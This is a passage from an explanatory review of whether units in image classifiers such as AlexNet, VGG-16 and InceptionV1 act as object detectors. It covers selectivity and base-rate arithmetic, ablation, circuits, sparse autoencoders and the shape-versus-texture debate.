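The index can mislead because a typical unit in these layers does not respond to most images at all, which pulls the averages towards zero. Gale and colleagues illustrate this with invented data. A unit that responds to only one image has an index of 1 for that image's class, even though it misses every other member. A unit that responds strongly to everything, but slightly more to every member of one class, has an index of only 0.06, although its top images all belong to that class.

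A unit can have a high index for more than one class. One real unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was the orangutan, which made up 14% of them.

### The monarch butterfly unit

The monarch butterfly unit described earlier has the highest precision in the first fully connected layer, with 59 monarchs among its top 60 images. But it does not respond at all to 72 of the 1,241 monarchs in the test set, and its responses to the rest are spread over its whole range, which goes up to 95. Even so, it looks like a detector by either measure, with a precision of 0.98 and a selectivity index of 0.92.

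The network classified all 1,241 of these monarchs correctly, including the 72 to which this unit did not respond. The network can therefore recognise a monarch without the unit's contribution.

The unit with the best recall at perfect precision, 8%, is in the second fully connected layer. It also responds most strongly to monarchs, and its recall corresponds to roughly 100 photographs. This measure is strict because it counts only the images in the class that activate the unit more strongly than every image outside the class. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a monarch sitting on a flower could count as an error if the photograph is labeled as the flower. Recall at 95% precision is less sensitive to such cases, and Gale and colleagues found similarly low values for it.

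Informedness gives a much more favourable result. The monarch unit scores 0.82, and the best unit in the study, another that responds to monarchs, scores 0.91.

### Are 99% of the responses wrong?

Gale and colleagues nevertheless report a false-alarm rate above 99% for both of these units at the thresholds that maximise informedness. Their methods section defines the false-alarm rate as the share of images outside the class that activate the unit above the threshold. The reported figure is impossible under that definition, because informedness is recall minus the false-alarm rate and recall cannot exceed 1. A unit with an informedness of 0.91 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.09.

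They go on to explain that over 99% of the images above the threshold are not monarchs. That is the share of responses that are wrong, or one minus precision, and it depends heavily on how rare monarchs are. Let p be the share of images that show a monarch, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate. Then:

share of responses that are right = p × R / (p × R + (1 − p) × F)

The paper's tables do not give recall and specificity for individual AlexNet units. Suppose that the monarch unit has a recall of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.90, which together give its informedness of 0.82. About 1 in 580 of the test images shows a monarch. The unit would respond to some 1,140 monarchs and 72,000 other images, so about 98% of its responses would be wrong. With the same recall and specificity, the result changes completely if monarchs are more common:

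| Share of images that show a monarch | Share of responses that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 580 | 1.6% |

Even as the share of responses that are wrong, "over 99%" is slightly too high. For the unit with an informedness of 0.91, that share is at most 98.1%, which would require a recall of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.09. The monarch unit, with an informedness of 0.82, did not respond to 72 monarchs, so its recall is at most 94% and at most about 98.7% of its responses are wrong.

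The printed figure does fit a lower threshold. About 122,000 images activate this unit at all, and 1,169 of them show monarchs, so just over 99% of its responses are to something else. It is unclear from the paper whether the figure was calculated this way. The correction makes little practical difference, since a unit that is wrong 98 times out of 100 is no more useful for detecting monarchs than one that is wrong 99 times.

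The choice of threshold matters more. Informedness gives one percentage point of recall the same weight as one percentage point of the false-alarm rate. In this test set, a point of recall is about 12 monarchs, while a point of the false-alarm rate is about 7,200 other photographs. Maximising informedness therefore sets the threshold far too low for most responses to be right. The threshold for the top 60 images admits almost no false alarms but misses 95% of the monarchs.

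Gale and colleagues' looser standard for a detector requires that, at some threshold, a unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. None of their measures tests this directly. To pass, the monarch unit would have to respond to at least 621 monarchs, and to more monarchs than other images, of which there are about 720,000. Only 1,169 monarchs excite it at all, so its false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.16%, roughly a sixtieth of the 10% assumed above. The low recall at 95% precision makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that any unit passes.

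A high informedness is also weak evidence that "monarch" is the right label. A unit that responded to all butterflies would score almost as well for monarchs, because other butterflies are only a tiny part of the remaining images. Oikarinen and colleagues found this weakness in a rescaled version of informedness, which often did not fall when they removed half of the correct labels. The plain difference between average responses, which is closely related to the selectivity index, had the same weakness.

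### From photographs to windows

Rarity is a much bigger problem in detection than in classification. A classifier classifies each photograph once, but a detector has to score many possible boxes within it, almost none of which fit an object.

A 64 by 64 pixel window that slides across a 224 by 224 pixel image in steps of 8 pixels has 21 positions in each direction, which gives 441 windows. Five sizes of square window from 32 to 160 pixels give 1,605 windows, and adding a wide and a tall version of each would roughly triple that number.

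A unit with a false-alarm rate of 10% for windows as well as photographs would raise about 160 false alarms per image from square windows alone. Limiting this to one per image would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.06%. A collection where one photograph in 580 shows a single monarch has more than 900,000 windows for each monarch. Even a unit that found every monarch would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million for half of its boxes to be right.

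These numbers are only a guide. False alarms cluster in neighbouring windows, and non-maximum suppression would remove many of them. A unit may also respond less often to a patch of sky than to a whole photograph of something else. But neither effect makes up for a false-alarm rate that is thousands of times too high.

### Faces and cats from unlabelled video

These base rates make another well-known claim about single units easier to judge. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) reported that a network trained without labels had developed detectors for faces, cat faces and human bodies. The network had a billion connections and learned by compressing and reconstructing single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Like a convolutional network, it processed small regions of the image, but it learned separate weights for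 each location.

The test for a face detector used 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest showed random objects. Each neuron's score was its best accuracy across 20 thresholds, with accuracy defined as the share of images on the correct side of the threshold. The best neuron reached 81.7%. Always answering "no face" gives 64.8%, so the neuron made a little over half as many errors as that strategy. The best of 100,000 simple filters, each a random patch of a training image, reached 74%.

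The best neurons for human bodies and cats reached 76.7% and 74.8% accuracy, on test sets with the same 64.8% baseline. The cat neuron made only about 28% fewer errors than the baseline. Le and colleagues chose the neuron and its threshold on the test images, which inflates the results a little, but they chose the simple filters the same way.

The face result is still impressive for a network that received no labels. When Le and colleagues removed every training frame in which a standard face detector found a face, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, about the level of a simple filter. The neuron's selectivity therefore depended on seeing faces in training.

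Faces made up 35% of the test images, far more than in ordinary video. The same program found faces in fewer than 3% of 100,000 sampled 60-by-60-pixel patches from the training frames. An accuracy of about 82% on the test set could result from, for instance, a recall of 0.74 and a false-alarm rate of 0.14. With those values, 74% of the neuron's responses on the test set would be to faces. If faces appeared in 3% of the images, only 14% of its responses would be to faces.

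Le and colleagues also found that the neuron's response changed little when they shifted a face, enlarged it or turned it sideways, though they tested this with only ten faces. This tolerance is useful for recognising a face but is a drawback for locating one, because a response that stays the same when the face moves does not indicate where the face is.

### Bus units and synthetic images

AlexNet is an old network, so Gale and colleagues also examined units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that Network Dissection had labelled "bus". They tested them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed a school bus, trolleybus or minibus. Their tables list 49 such units from three networks, two trained on scenes and one on objects.

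No unit had more than 58 buses among its 100 strongest images. In the GoogLeNet trained on objects, the unit with the highest overlap score for "bus" had none. The best-matching unit in VGG-16 had 53, and its average response was about ten times higher for buses than for other images. If its top 100 images are counted as detections, it had 53 hits and 47 false alarms, and it missed 247 of the 300 buses. It also gave some response to 99% of the buses and 49% of the other images.

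These units are sensitive to buses. Only 0.3% of the photographs show a bus, so 53 in the top 100 is more than 170 times the number expected by chance. Some of the errors may be trams or vans, which have separate classes in ImageNet. The test gives good reason to doubt the label "bus detector", but it does not show that the overlap scores were wrong. Network Dissection measures whether the active region lies on a bus, while Gale and colleagues measured whether a strong response means that the photograph shows one.

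Gale and colleagues also made 100 synthetic images for each unit. Five or six people looked at each set and reported whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the viewers agreed that the images had one in common for 4.3% of the units in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% in the first fully connected layer.

In the output layer, where training assigns every unit a class, the figure was 59%, so the test missed about four in ten units that stand for a kind of object. It probably underestimates the share of such units in the hidden layers too. Participants also had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit that responds to fur would not count.

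When people agreed on an object for a hidden-layer unit, that object usually did not match the class of the image that activated the unit most. The two matched for 34% of these units in the last convolutional layer and 23% in the first fully connected layer, compared with 95% in the output layer. For one convolutional unit, everyone saw dogs and the image that activated it most showed a retriever, but the class with the highest selectivity index was "monitor".

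### Objects coded by groups of units

Someone who thinks networks contain object detectors can accept all these results and reply that single units were the wrong thing to test. If a network represents a dog by a pattern across many units, the group may be a good dog detector even if each unit is a poor one.

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, had already found evidence for this in a network with AlexNet's architecture. They defined a grandmother cell as a filter with both high precision and high recall, and scored each of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer by average precision. The inputs were PASCAL VOC objects cropped to their ground-truth bounding boxes, so the test did not require locating the objects.

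Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a filter that came close to detecting the class on its own. For most of the others, precision fell steeply even at modest recall. Agrawal and colleagues then trained classifiers on growing groups of filters. People needed one filter to reach half of the full performance and 15 to reach 90%, while cows needed 15 and 100 filters respectively. Most classes needed about 30 to 40 filters to reach 90%.

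These single filters look better than those in Gale and colleagues' study, partly because the test was easier. PASCAL VOC has 20 broad classes, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 narrow ones. "Person" is also by far the most common class in PASCAL VOC, so even a filter that responded at random would have a higher average precision for people than for cows.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, extended the comparison to position. They used the outlines in Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection, and learned a weight w(k) for every filter k and each concept. At each position of the activation maps, the combined response is

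M = σ( Σ w(k) × 1[A(k) > T(k)] ), summed over all filters

A(k) is the filter's activation, T(k) is its threshold from Network Dissection, and the bracket is 1 if the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and positions where this value is above one half count as part of the object.

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination of filters marked the object's region at least as well as the best single filter for 76% of the concepts. In a separate test of whether the concept was present in an image, the combination matched or beat the best single filter for 88%. Most failures involved concepts with few training examples or very small objects. Performance at marking objects peaked at about 16 filters.

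Fong and Vedaldi also found that in many images the best single filter for "dog" did not overlap the dog at all, often because no activation reached the threshold. Filters can also serve several classes. One seems to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it is useful for all three classes but a poor detector of any one of them.

The reply is therefore right that a layer contains much more information about objects than its best unit. But accepting it means giving up the original claim, because the filters no longer detect anything on their own. In both studies, the weights were learned from labelled objects, much like the regressor in Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' study of parts. The original network also combines its units, but it learned to do so from image labels, to name what a photograph shows.

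Group codes have difficulty with several objects at once. If a dog and a cat are each represented by a pattern across the same units, the sum of the two patterns may be ambiguous. Gale and colleagues describe earlier work in which small recurrent networks, which process items in sequence, developed perfectly selective units when they had to remember several words together, but not when they learned words one at a time. They suggest that an image classifier may lack such units because it has to identify only one image at a time, but caution that the difference in size between the recurrent networks and the classifier could also explain their absence.

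A convolutional layer can avoid some of this ambiguity because it has a separate pattern of activations at every position. Agrawal and colleagues tested how much those positions matter by replacing each filter's 6-by-6 map with its highest value. Classification on PASCAL VOC fell only slightly, from 65.6 to 62.5 mAP, but detection fell from 47.6 to 25.4. The detector had to score thousands of candidate boxes, and without positions it could no longer distinguish a box that fitted a dog from one with only a dog's head in the corner.

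## Switching units off and tracing their connections

Most of the tests so far only recorded how units respond to pictures. To find out whether a network uses a unit's response, researchers ablate the unit, which means setting its output to zero, and measure how classification changes.

Ablating a unit does not show what it responds to, so its label still has to come from other tests. If a unit labelled "bed" actually responded to folded white cloth, switching it off would still make the network worse at recognising bedrooms, because bedrooms contain both.

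### Selective units and overall accuracy

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues tested whether a network depends most on the units most selective for one class. They used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero (in the convolutional networks, its whole activation map) and compared the rise in error with the unit's selectivity index.

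A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage caused by removing it. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Almost all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing others.

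Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes rather than features, so the result may not apply to units that respond to wheels or fur.

### The bed unit

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. When they removed a unit that responds to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

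These results are compatible with the earlier ones. If each of C classes has the same number of test images, then

overall drop = (1/C) × Σ drop(c), summed over all classes c

A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms together account for about half of the 0.2 points lost. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that removing more selective units tends to reduce overall accuracy less. But removing them does more harm to the class that suffers most. Removing a unit that helps a little with many classes lowers the average more than removing a specialised unit that a few classes depend on heavily.

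Among 365 classes, the worst-hit one will sometimes show a large drop in accuracy by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units, which lowered the worst-hit class's accuracy less than removing real units did. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

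The labels from Network Dissection also predict something about a unit's function. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to predict, from a unit's overlap with each labelled concept, which class would lose the most accuracy if the unit were removed. On networks it had not seen, the model picked the correct class out of 365 for 39% of the units. This is good evidence that the overlap scores are more than noise, although a unit that responds to white cloth but is labelled "bed" would help the model just as much.

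How much a network depends on single units varies with its training. Zhou and colleagues trained one version of a network with a random half of the units in the last convolutional layer switched off at every step. Removing any one of those units from the finished network then lowered accuracy on individual classes much less, and fewer of the units matched a concept. Overall accuracy was only 2% lower.

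### The units behind a ski resort

Removing several units together has a much larger effect. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scenes. For each scene, they ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt performance on the training images, then removed groups of them and tested the network on new images.

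The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts match snow, mountains, houses and trees. With these four switched off, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The table shows the result of switching off the top 20.

| Units left on | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
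| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern holds for other scenes. On average, removing a scene's top 20 units reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6%.

Bau and colleagues conclude that object detection by these units is not spurious. This conclusion is fair if "detection" means responding to something the network needs in order to name the scene. But a ski resort with two houses gets the same label as one with ten, so the experiment did not require the house unit to distinguish between the two resorts.

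Another unit in the same layer shows that a response can indicate an object's presence but match its extent poorly. The unit responds to airplanes, although the training labels did not include them. On ImageNet photographs, a simple threshold on its peak response separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. If recall and specificity are both 85.6%, and two ImageNet classes in a thousand are airplanes, only about 1% of the images above the threshold would show airplanes. In scene photographs, the unit's active region overlapped the airplanes' outlines with an IoU of 0.09. A segmentation network drew those outlines, so its errors may account for some of the mismatch.

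Units can also respond where their object is absent, and these false detections can change the network's answer. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for a person to notice, and the network then classified it as a bedroom. The responses of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, while the units for beds, heads and sofas responded more strongly in places where there were none.

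### Training a network without selective units

*Selectivity considered harmful* describes two weaknesses of ablation. If three units respond to beds, removing one may change little even though the network relies on that response. Ablation also removes a unit from a network that has already learned to work with it, so it cannot show whether the network had to learn such a unit.

Leavitt and Morcos, who wrote that paper, therefore changed the training. They added a term to the usual classification loss:

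loss = classification error − α × average selectivity index

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them. With α at −1, the average selectivity index in a ResNet-18 fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. With α at −3, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the extra term. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α tested, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%.

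Selectivity might have shifted from single units to combinations of them. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted combination of units and found that this too became less selective as the penalty grew. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best combinations stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty, so information about classes was still easy to read from groups of units close to the output.

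This is consistent with the ski resort experiment, because a network that has learned specialised units depends on them even though a different network can do the same task with fewer. The result also applies more to a monarch butterfly unit than to a wheel unit. Wheels appear on cars, bicycles and tractors, so a unit that finds every wheel may have only a modest index for any one class, and the penalty would discourage it less.

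### How weights assemble a car and a dog's head

An ablation switches a unit off to see what effect it has. The alternative is to work out what makes the unit respond by reading the weights that connect it to earlier units. *Zoom In* does this for InceptionV1, and uses the term "circuit" for a small group of units and the weights between them.

A car unit in the middle layers has a filter with large weights on window units at the top and large weights on wheel units at the bottom. The unit therefore responds more to windows above wheels than to the reverse, so it is sensitive to the arrangement of car parts, not just their number.

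A filter only adds up weighted responses and a constant, though, so it does not require both parts. If the constant is −1.5 and the large weights are all 1, a window and a wheel in the right places, each with an activation of 1, give 0.5. Two wheels with no window give the same result. Activations have no upper limit, so a strong enough response to one part can make up for the absence of another, unless other weights prevent it. The sum also does not depend on whether the parts belong to the same car. If two cars stand bumper to bumper, the windows of one and the wheels of the other can fall within the area the filter covers.

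The circuit for dog heads is more elaborate. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored sets of units, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads, and each set inhibits the other. Some of these units respond to a head with a neck, and their weights favour only a head on the correct side of the neck. Later units respond to heads facing either direction. *Zoom In* points out that the network could have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, but instead learned to handle the two directions separately before merging them. Some more direct connections bypass the two sets.

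The merging step preserves some information about position. The weights are shifted in different directions for the two cases, so that the snout ends up at the same point whichever way the dog faces. But the merged unit no longer indicates which way the dog is facing. Drawing a box around the dog requires knowing which side of the head the body is on, and that information is in the earlier, one-sided units.

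### Cars stored in dog units

In the layer after the car unit, InceptionV1 spreads the car response over several units that seem mainly to respond to dogs, instead of having another unit just for cars. *Zoom In* calls this superposition and suggests that it lets the network represent more features than it has units. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can distinguish a response to a car from a response to a dog.

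That saving is reasonable for a classifier whose training photographs mostly show one main object. It could cause trouble for detection when a dog leans out of a car window, because both responses arise at nearly the same position.

Superposition also complicates ablation, because switching off one of these units could lower accuracy on cars without the unit being a car detector. Superposition makes weights harder to interpret as well. *Zoom In* points out that if two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, so one can no longer interpret it as linking a part to an object.

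### The case for curve detectors

The most thorough case for calling any unit in InceptionV1 a detector is for a family of curve units in an early layer. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at a different orientation. *Zoom In* reports that images synthesised to excite these units contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite them most. Photographs that excite them moderately tend to show flawed curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle.

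The researchers also drew artificial curves, varying the orientation, curvature and background. The units responded to curves near their expected orientations and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one unit, its response faded and the response of the unit for the next orientation grew. Plotting a unit's response against orientation gives a tuning curve, a standard tool in the study of animal vision.

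The weights support the same conclusion. Each unit has positive weights on simpler curve units arranged along its curve, and negative weights on those for the opposite orientation. Units in the next layer combine these responses to represent circles and spirals. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how the learned network works. On artificial curves, the hand-built units responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

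These tests compensate for each other's weaknesses. Curves in photographs often belong to objects such as clocks and wheels, so a unit might be responding to the object instead of the curve. Drawn curves remove the object, and although they might not resemble anything in a photograph, the photographs show that the units respond to real curves too. The hand-built version is the most demanding test, because an explanation that left out something essential would probably fail to reproduce the responses. *Zoom In* still allows that the units might occasionally respond to something else. The group gave no figures for recall, because weak responses vastly outnumber strong ones and mistakes in labelling them would dominate the result.

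There is less evidence that networks detect whole objects. The closest case is the dog-head circuit, which is supported by synthetic images, photographs and a reading of the weights. *Zoom In* suggests also testing it with a 3D model of a dog's head rendered from different angles, but notes that such tests take a lot of effort for complex features. The decisive experiment would be to edit the circuit's weights and see whether the responses change as predicted, but *Zoom In* leaves this to a future article. Even if the circuit passed all these tests, they would only show that it detects dogs' heads, not whole dogs.

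### Sparse autoencoders

If single units mix several meanings, one can try to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It turns the list of activations x at one position into a longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from z:

z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and large values in z. This is meant to give each feature a single meaning, even where the units have several. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to InceptionV1's early layers and found curve features for orientations that had seemed to have none. The method also split some of the units with several meanings into simpler features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of features spread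 across layers, but acknowledges that there is still no overview of the whole network.

Researchers can also change a feature directly. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) recorded the reconstruction error x − x̂, changed one value in z, decoded the result and added the error back, so any change in the output must come from the edited feature. They studied two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. Editing features for bird markings changed the predicted species in the expected way.

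A feature's position on the map can be misleading, however. Transformers mix information from the entire image at every layer, and Han, Kim and Kwak found in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) that the patches where a feature is active often differ from the patches that activate it. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also depended on the eyes and nose. Inserting the patches identified by causal tracing into images restored the feature's activation better than inserting the patches where it had been most active. Large receptive fields create a similar risk in convolutional networks.

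Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared two interventions on a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft. Sharma picked eight features by eye, including ones for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most. One intervention blurred the part of the picture where the feature peaked, and the other set the feature to zero at every position without changing the picture.

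| Intervention | Average fall in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the region around the feature's peak | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same size | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Set a random feature to zero everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

The features mark regions that matter, but the network depends little on any one feature. Blurring the landing gear removes all the information the network could use from that region, while zeroing the feature removes only one of 8,192 features that can describe it. Sharma notes that zeroing one feature may understate the importance of the broader concept if several features share it, and proposes removing related features as a group.

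These features also indicate extent poorly. The map has only 7 by 7 positions, and the blurred region covers up to 3 by 3 of them, nearly a fifth of the picture. Sharma cropped every photograph to a box supplied with the dataset before training, so the network never had to locate the aircraft.

### Effects on names and effects on places

All the classifier experiments measure a change in a label or its score. An ablation can test a unit's role in locating things only if the network's output includes locations.

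Image generators have such an output. Bau and colleagues also examined a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels and left the buildings intact. Switching on 20 door units at a chosen position usually added a door if the position was on a building, but almost never did if it was in the sky. In this network, the position of a response helps determine where an object appears. But a generator's units help draw objects, so the result does not show that a classifier's units find them.

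Stevens and colleagues address the question more directly by adding a decoder that labels each part of a photograph. Suppressing a feature for sand or grass changed the labels for that material but not for the rest of the scene, which shows that the feature contributes to where the decoder puts the label. However, sand and grass do not come in separate instances, so the experiment could not test counting.

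Switching off the bed unit in the scene classifier lowers its accuracy on bedrooms by 15 percentage points. The unit could make this full contribution by responding somewhere on a pillow, without indicating where the bed ends or whether there is a second bed beside it.

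## What training on image labels leaves undetermined

A classifier's training loss depends only on the correct label and the probability that the network assigns to it. Two networks whose probabilities match on every training image therefore have the same loss, even if one responds to the whole dog and the other only to its collar. More generally, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) argues that ordinary training does not prevent a model from relying entirely on cues that merely accompany the right label, and that labelled images may not be enough to identify the right cue.

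### A duck on a lake

Choe and colleagues made this problem precise for localisation. Choe and colleagues treat an image as a bag of small overlapping patches. Each patch shows one cue M from a finite list, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, sky or water. Let Y be 1 if the image has the label "duck", and let T be 1 if the patch belongs to the duck. The learner sees Y but never T. It scores each patch by the probability that an image containing such a patch has the label,

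s(M) = P(Y = 1 | M)

and marks every patch whose score is at least τ. Their lemma states that some threshold τ marks exactly the object's patches if and only if

P(Y = 1 | M_fg) / P(Y = 1 | M_bg) ≥ 1

for every foreground cue M_fg and every background cue M_bg, ignoring cases of probability zero.

The proof first assumes that the condition holds and sets τ to the highest score of any background cue. No foreground cue then scores below τ, and no background cue scores above it. Conversely, if some τ marks exactly the object, every foreground cue scores at least τ and every background cue scores less, so the ratio is above 1. Choe and colleagues rule out ties at τ by assuming that scores vary continuously. Ties can occur with a finite list of cues, in which case every foreground cue must score strictly higher than every background cue.

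Suppose that the head scores 0.95, water 0.6 and feet 0.4.

| Threshold | Patches marked as duck | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Head | Misses the feet |
| 0.5 | Head and water | Includes the water, misses the feet |
| 0.3 | Head, water and feet | Includes the water |

No threshold includes the feet while excluding the water. More photographs of the same kind would not help, because the lemma already assumes the learner has the exact probabilities.

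Choe and colleagues conclude that no method trained on image labels can make a correct prediction in such a case. This conclusion is broader than the lemma, which covers only methods that apply a threshold to this particular score. Another method could be built on the assumption that objects are compact or lie near the centre of the picture, but that assumption would have to come from somewhere other than the labels.

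The lemma also requires perfect detection, which benchmarks do not. If the head fills 20 patches and the feet fill 4, a threshold of 0.7 keeps only the head and gives an IoU of 20/24 = 0.83, well above the usual pass mark of 0.5. If the low-scoring cue were a body of 60 patches instead of the feet, the IoU would be 20/80 = 0.25.

### Lakes without ducks

Each score is the fraction of a feature's patches that come from photographs labelled "duck". Suppose the training set has 1,000 patches of water, 600 of them in duck photographs. It also has 100 patches of webbed feet, 40 of them in duck photographs and 60 in photographs of geese and gulls. Water then scores 0.6 and webbed feet score 0.4.

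Adding photographs of empty lakes, labelled "not duck", with another 1,000 patches of water lowers the score for water to 600/2,000 = 0.3. The score for feet stays at 0.4, so a threshold of 0.35 marks the whole duck and none of the lake. Any number of new water patches above 500 would have brought the score for water below the score for feet. But if the new photographs also included geese, with 40 patches of webbed feet, the score for feet would drop to 40/140 = 0.29, again below the score for water.

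Choe and colleagues propose this remedy, along with collecting more duck photographs that show the feet. They explain the example by noting that duck photographs contain more lake than feet. However, the problem depends on how often each cue appears without the label, and rarity alone does not cause it. If only ducks had webbed feet, a patch of feet would score 1 however rarely it appeared.

### Naming objects from small patches

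Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built classifiers that treat an image as a bag of patches. They replaced many of the 3-by-3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 filters, so that each activation in the last layer depends only on a small square patch of the image. The resulting BagNet scores every patch for every class and averages each class's scores across the patches, so it cannot use their arrangement.

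When BagNet used squares of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture, its top five guesses included the correct label for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. A network can therefore classify most ImageNet photographs without representing how an object's parts fit together.

The squares that counted most were often on the object, such as a flamingo's beak. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people like to be photographed holding up their catch. When the task is to draw a box around the fish, the fingers are background, but they probably score higher than a plain stretch of the fish's side. The problem described in the duck example therefore also occurs in a real network.

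Training on image labels also leaves the number of parts undetermined. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for a network of this type, a picture of only five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

Yet BagNet made little use of some backgrounds, such as the forest behind a deer, and most of its evidence lay around the shapes of objects. Each score also has an unusually exact position because it depends on only a small square of the image. BagNet can therefore indicate quite well where parts of a deer are, even though it cannot represent the whole animal.

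Brendel and Bethge also looked for signs that ordinary classifiers work similarly. They scrambled photographs with an algorithm that roughly preserves local features but destroys the overall layout, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. When they covered several parts of an image that were more than about 30 pixels apart, the combined effect on VGG-16 was close to the sum of the effects of covering each part alone. Deeper networks combined information from distant parts more, so VGG-16 resembles BagNet most closely.

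### Scrambled and repainted objects

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) rearranged the parts of silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers kept the overall shape but altered the contour locally, people had no difficulty and the networks failed.

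They also filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object, such as a teapot with the texture of a golf ball. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five images, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, summarises the result as classification by texture, which makes it sound more clear-cut than it was.

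A better-known experiment by Robert Geirhos and others used a similar conflict between shape and texture, and led many researchers to believe that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows why its scores are hard to interpret. The usual score is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue, so a network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% scores the same as one that names them in 80% and 20%. Choosing from all the ImageNet classes, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of these pictures and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds a strong preference for texture in standard networks on a set of conflicting images, and a shift towards shape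 when language guides the training.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided the conflict by removing one kind of information at a time. They cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the squares, or smoothed away fine texture while keeping the edges. Twenty people and a range of networks then sorted the altered images into 16 categories. The table shows what share of their original accuracy they kept.

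| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 by 6 grid | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
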